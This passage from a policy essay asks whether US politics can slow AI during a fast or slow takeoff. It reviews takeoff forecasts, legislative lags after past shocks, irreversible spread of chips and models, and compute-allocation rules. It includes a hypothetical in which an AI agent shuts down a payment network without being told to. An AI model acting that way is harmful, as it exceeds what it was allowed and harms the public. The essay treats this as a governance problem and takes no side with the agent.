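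The attacks don't seem to have changed policy. The author found Washington's policymakers mostly paralyzed in February but hurrying to write AI plans by late March, before the attacks on Altman. Mythos clearly led to the federal measures that followed in May and June. It is more plausible that the attacks affected local officials, since a councilman who has seen a colleague's front door full of bullet holes may hesitate to approve a data center. But opponents were already winning local fights with petitions and votes.

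Violence is a poor way to slow AI because it does not stop a training run, nobody can adjust it as evidence comes in, and a death is irreversible. It could also make slowing AI harder if companies become more secretive or politicians associate all critics with the attackers. Miller thinks the right amount of stigma would hurt nobody, but the April attacks suggest that some people will turn to violence long before the stigma is strong enough to stop the industry.

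### Federal overrides and a changing president

The federal government has also tried to remove state restrictions on AI, mainly through President Trump's December 2025 executive order against "onerous" state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order cannot repeal those laws, but it threatens to withhold federal money from states that have them. The threat works only as far as states fear losing the money and courts allow it to be withheld. Congress could override the laws directly, but the Senate had refused to do so earlier that year.

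The order came before most states had done much about AI, and a later president can withdraw it. It was poorly targeted from a safety point of view, because a law that makes developers report dangerous incidents could count as onerous just as easily as a badly written one. The argument about competition was also inconsistent with the same administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which Lawfare's podcast on the order discussed.

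So far, the order has threatened states more than it has stopped them. New York and Texas both limited data center construction in 2026, though those limits did not apply to AI itself. The clearest case of the federal government imposing its will that year was the Fable recall, when it restricted AI on national security grounds over an American company's objections. A government that cares about competing with rivals will not always choose faster AI development, particularly if it thinks a model could also help those rivals.

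Trump's statements in the fall gave little indication of what the government would do next. On September 14, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, he set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he told reporters he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

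The administration's secret framework was in place throughout these months, even when the president called the danger a hoax. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Such a policy can change quickly in either direction without a vote or a public hearing. A new scare could bring another recall, and a fall in the stock market or a Chinese breakthrough could lead the president to drop the controls.

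## Whether political mobilization can keep pace with takeoff

Federal officials needed one day to take Fable 5 offline. A lasting limit on AI research would take much longer, because it would have to get through Congress. If takeoff lasts less than a year, the government will have to rely on emergency orders and on laws it passed beforehand. If takeoff lasts ten years, legislators will have time to pass laws, see them fail and rewrite them, although some kinds of control over AI may no longer be possible by then.

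### How long takeoff might last

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates how much faster AI would improve once it could do AI research without people. It gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would happen within one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would happen within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 percent within one year and 10 percent within four months. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate three years of progress means a thousandfold increase. But Forethought's figures also leave about a 40 percent chance of less than three years of progress in the first year.

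The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the time from an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland puts the chance of a gap of less than a year at 30 percent, and of less than three years at 60 percent. The model's own estimates were 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised both, partly because AI might also speed up chipmaking and the wider economy, effects the model leaves out.

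The project's latest forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), predicts a somewhat slower takeoff than before. It now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better methods. Halstead also allowed for a 25 percent chance that steps missing from the forecasting model would stretch even the quickest takeoffs to at least six months.

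The estimates vary so much because they depend on whether research gets easier or harder as AI takes it over. As AI systems develop better research taste, or judgment about which experiments to run, they get more out of each experiment. But good ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before, and takeoff can be over in months. Otherwise, it may stall until more chips arrive.

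Small differences in this process have large effects. Suppose that takeoff requires ten doublings and the first takes six months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | First two doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent shorter | 10 months | 19 months |
| The same | 12 months | 5 years |
| 10 percent longer | 13 months | 8 years |

In these invented scenarios, AI capability has doubled about 2.6 times after a year in the fastest case and about twice in the others. Few legislators would notice the difference, even though the fastest takeoff has only seven months left.

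Other forecasters expect AI to take over research later. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, which measures what AI models can do, gives late 2032 as its median date for AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research and development, on deliberately conservative assumptions. METR's model has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Project's has 33. METR objects that changing one of those 33 could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In most runs of METR's model, research output still grows at least 300-fold by 2035, so a later start would not guarantee a slow takeoff.

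The slowest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. If AI automated coding in 2028 and these forecasts were right, takeoff would last about two decades.

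The forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. AI could automate software engineering years before it beat good professionals in every other office job, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the later date. Lifland and colleagues also forecast how fast AI could advance if nobody slowed it down, whereas a forecast of what will happen has to allow for wars, recessions and regulation. Their short takeoffs assume no political response, so they are not evidence that a political response would fail. The institute also polled its panels in April and May 2026, before most of the acceleration that Amodei describes. The rest of the disagreement is probably about how much AI will speed up AI research, which has not been happening long enough to settle the question.

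### From a scare to a slowdown

The delay in the feedback equation is the sum of four political delays. Something has to alarm people (the trigger), the public has to demand action (opinion), the government has to adopt a rule (law), and the rule has to change what companies do with their chips (physical effect).

The trigger for political mobilization may come late because companies use their strongest models internally, out of public view. Institutions can also misread a fast trend in plain view. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. Growth stayed at roughly 25 percent a year.

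Public opinion may need less time to shift, since most Americans already distrust AI, but AI has been slow to become a priority for them. When Lifland and colleagues graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, they found that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Their biggest error was about how important the public would consider AI, where the survey they had chosen showed no progress. They suspect they picked a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. Still, AI has kept closer to the scenario's pace than the public's priorities have.

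How soon a law would affect the supply of compute depends on what it restricts. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a big data center realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. If a law stopped new permits, companies could keep opening sites they had already started for about that long. Even if Congress passed the law 45 days after a scare, it wouldn't do much to the supply of compute until roughly 20 to 25 months after the scare, which is longer than Gan's whole takeoff. A ban on delivering chips or connecting finished buildings to the grid would work sooner. A limit on how companies use the chips they already have could work almost immediately.

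### Laws passed after earlier shocks

Congress has sometimes acted very quickly after a shock, but speed in passing a law has not always meant speed in applying it.

| Shock | Law | From shock to signature | From signature to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers' failure, September 2008 | Bank bailout | 18 days | Less than four weeks |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Patriot Act | 45 days | Immediate for most powers |
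| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | About 8 months | 27 months for audits of companies' financial controls |
| Lehman Brothers' failure, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | 5 years for limits on banks' speculative trading |

The two fastest laws were rough. The Treasury's first draft of the bailout was three pages long, and the House voted down a later version before Congress passed it. Less than two weeks after the signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, and within six weeks it had dropped its original plan to buy bad mortgage assets. Officials could correct this mistake because the law was loosely written.

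The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, took far longer to correct. The government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized this. Congress ended the program that year, almost 14 years after the September 11 attacks.

Taking longer did not always prevent problems, however. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting, required audits so expensive for small companies that Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for banks, left so many details to regulators that some of its main limits took years to put in place.

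Preparation mattered as well as speed. A Senate committee had held months of hearings after Enron's collapse and had approved a bill a week before WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. That admission gave Congress a reason to finish the bill, and President George W. Bush signed the final version 35 days later. Much of the Patriot Act was also ready in advance, because the Justice Department had wanted many of the act's powers for years. A crisis tends to help whoever already has a draft, whether the draft is good or bad.

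A law can also stall after a president signs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government had yet to settle which incidents companies must report.

### The new Congress and the 2028 election

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

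Leicht told ChinaTalk that members of Congress would look to post-election polls to see how much voters cared about AI. In those polls, voters wanted a crackdown on AI but ranked it last among their reasons for voting.

Subpoenas may be the new majority's fastest tool because they do not need the president's approval. A committee could demand records of how a company uses its unreleased models, and those records might alarm the public earlier than an accident would. Passing a law is harder, because Trump has to sign it or two-thirds of each house has to override his veto. Congress could attach AI rules to a bill that many Republicans want, such as the annual defense bill, which it passed over Trump's veto in January 2021. But the defense bill usually passes in December, so the rules might not become law until about a year after the new Congress meets.

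The political mood could also change before then. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that in 2023, OpenAI supported licenses for powerful models and governments held a summit on AI safety. Within a few years, the federal government was fighting state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In 2025, Leicht warned of a swing toward "vengefully strict regulation" of technology companies after the midterms or a Democratic victory in 2028. A war with China could push AI policy aside altogether.

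Americans elect their next president in November 2028, and the winner takes office on January 20, 2029. Whether this is soon enough depends on when takeoff begins. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the AI Futures Project team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030.

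If takeoff started in mid-2027 and lasted 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, it would end around the end of 2028, after the election but before the inauguration. Lifland and colleagues get the mid-2027 start by assuming AI continues at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. If takeoff started in mid-2028, the new president would be in office for about the last 11 months of it, including the final three, which carry three quarters of the risk in Gan's scenario. Rodriguez and Cox give Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, which would make it one of the new president's first problems.

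### One trigger, two takeoffs

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an AI agent shuts down a payment network for two days. Its developer admits that the agent was running inside the company and that nobody had told it to attack anything. The developer has also just reached the automated coder milestone. The table compares a takeoff lasting ten months from that day with one lasting ten years. The political dates show when Congress and the president could act if they moved as fast as they have in the past.

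| Date | Possible political step | Ten-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2027 | Emergency order, as fast as the Fable recall | Just begun | Just begun |
| Mid-April 2027 | Emergency law, as fast as the Patriot Act | 15% of the time gone | 1% |
| Late October 2027 | Reform law, as fast as Sarbanes-Oxley | 78% | 7% |
| November 2028 | Presidential election | Over for ten months | 17% |
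| January 2029 | Detailed law, as fast as Dodd-Frank | Over for a year | 18% |
| April to October 2029 | A permit halt from October 2027 starts to limit compute | Over | 22–27% |

In the ten-month takeoff, no federal election comes in time and a halt on permits achieves nothing. The April law could help if it limited what companies do with the chips they already have. The October law might also help if it took effect as soon as the president signed it. If this takeoff has the same shape as Gan's, the first half of the climb takes about five-sixths of the time, so the law would arrive two weeks before the steep second half. A law with 27 months of preparation, like the Sarbanes-Oxley audits, would take effect too late to help.

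The outcome also depends on the scare coming at the start. If it came halfway through the takeoff, about 50 days would remain, barely more than Congress took to pass the Patriot Act. Legislators would also be debating an incident caused by a model the company had already replaced.

The ten-year takeoff leaves much more time for a political response. Five federal elections take place before it ends in March 2037, a halt on permits starts to affect compute about a quarter of the way through, and Congress can correct a bad law several times. The difficulty is keeping people's attention, because if the takeoff has the same shape, the steep part begins in July 2035, more than eight years after the scare. A law passed in 2027 has to survive until then and still make sense. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 law on home audio taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost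 as soon as Congress passed it.

### What later governments could not undo

A long takeoff also gives chips, algorithms and models more time to spread. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI once they decided to. Barnett works at MIRI, where many people favor stopping the race to superintelligence. He starts from an international system that bans training runs above a set amount of compute, moves AI chips into monitored data centers, and restricts research that would make the limit useless. People could keep using existing AI models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

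Barnett lists 15 developments that would undermine such a system and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table groups them by what governments would lose control of.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Ways to cheat the monitoring | Existing or new chips that governments cannot track | |
| **Algorithms** | | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | More efficient training; new kinds of AI |
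| **Models** | | | Training or releasing a dangerous model; releasing one that can run without people |
| **Politics** | Companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics | |

Governments could still keep track of most AI chips, because the large majority of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few big data centers, and a handful of factories make almost all the best chips. Smuggled chips are much harder to find, since they leave no reliable records. If a government hid chips in secret buildings, a later government could reveal them. But once chips had spread among many owners and countries, it might be impossible to recover them.

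Algorithms are harder to control because researchers cannot unlearn a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fast rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today could be trained on one chip in about 27 months, compared with the eight years calculated earlier for the slow rate. If a government waited until the 2028 election to act, its limit on large training runs might then no longer stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

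Models pose the hardest problem. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. So once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch every small group of chips that could run it, instead of a limited number of huge data centers, and late action could fail no matter how strict it was. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can greatly speed up AI research, even if it could not cause a disaster by itself. By that definition, the first dangerous model may appear near the start of takeoff.

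Three of the four reversible developments are political, and none of the almost irreversible ones are. Public anger can weaken AI companies' influence or make a government more willing to accept inspections and enforce its rules, but it cannot undo the leak of a model. Backlash could also help with one of the difficult cases, public dependence on AI. Barnett worries that people will come to depend on AI and oppose any restraint, but thinks job losses and misuse might counteract this.

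Barnett says nobody will be able to recognize the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. This argument is hard to limit to any particular period, because it would have applied in 2023 and would apply equally in 2035 if AI had stalled. He partly answers the problem by recommending fairly modest measures rather than an immediate halt. He wants governments to locate AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and build some trust between the United States and China.

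The grades are also Barnett's judgments rather than measurements, and they matter most if governments want near-certainty that nobody is cheating. A country that only wanted to slow its own companies for a year could tolerate some untracked chips. Even an imperfect limit would delay the algorithms and models that later governments could not withdraw.

### Preparing to act within days

Governments could avoid much of the delay by preparing before a scare. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now but spend almost any amount of money on the ability to regulate it later. Recruiting experts, setting up secure tests and writing flexible legal powers takes years. Winter and Bullock expect this work to come too late if it starts only when the danger is obvious, and they warn that an unprepared government might regulate harshly without protecting the public.

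They also argued in April 2026 that such preparation was more realistic than a moratorium on data centers, which they thought had little chance of becoming law soon. New York's statewide pause came three months later, though through an executive order rather than an act of the legislature. Politics had moved faster than they expected, while public salience had risen more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

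The AI Futures Project thinks the federal government would need almost no preparation to make American companies slow down. The simplest rule would require them to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training stronger models. This would be temporary, while officials set up something more flexible. For example, companies might have to give at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. Auditors working inside the companies would check that they complied.

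Such rules would nearly remove the physical delay because they apply to chips that are already running. The project recommends trying them now, with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent, so that the government has a tested version when it needs one. Nobody has tested them yet, and the project says it developed the proposals in less than a week. It also estimates that slowing down in the United States alone would gain at most about a year.

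A law could also tighten limits automatically once AI reached a level of capability set in advance. The project warns against relying on the automated coder as that trigger, though it is an obvious choice. By the time everyone agreed that a company had reached it, AI might have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government might have changed its mind.

Another of the project's proposals avoids this problem because it needs no trigger, so Congress would not have to know how fast the takeoff would be. Under this proposal, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In a ten-year takeoff, a nine-month-old model would usually be only slightly worse than the newest one. In a ten-month takeoff, nine months would be most of the takeoff, so the rule would slow research dramatically.

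Rules like these need an agency with enough people to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate new models before release but would not let it block them. If the evaluation missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and track its progress, and says no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Support from a leading developer could make a law to build such institutions easier to pass than a law to limit research.

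An agency that can stop research within days can also abuse that power. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on compute would apply equally to every frontier company, whereas limits based on officials' estimates of risk would let a government punish a company it disliked. Compute limits may therefore be safer in an emergency, even though limits based on good risk estimates would do less damage to harmless work.

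Some preparation can begin without a new law. Companies can let auditors in voluntarily, and IFP recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to verify a future agreement. Some officials have at least heard the case for acting early. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management in September. Congress could draft an emergency law in 2027 and pass it after the next scare, as it did with Sarbanes-Oxley. But it cannot train auditors or find missing chips in 45 days, so that work has to start while AI is still a low priority for most voters.
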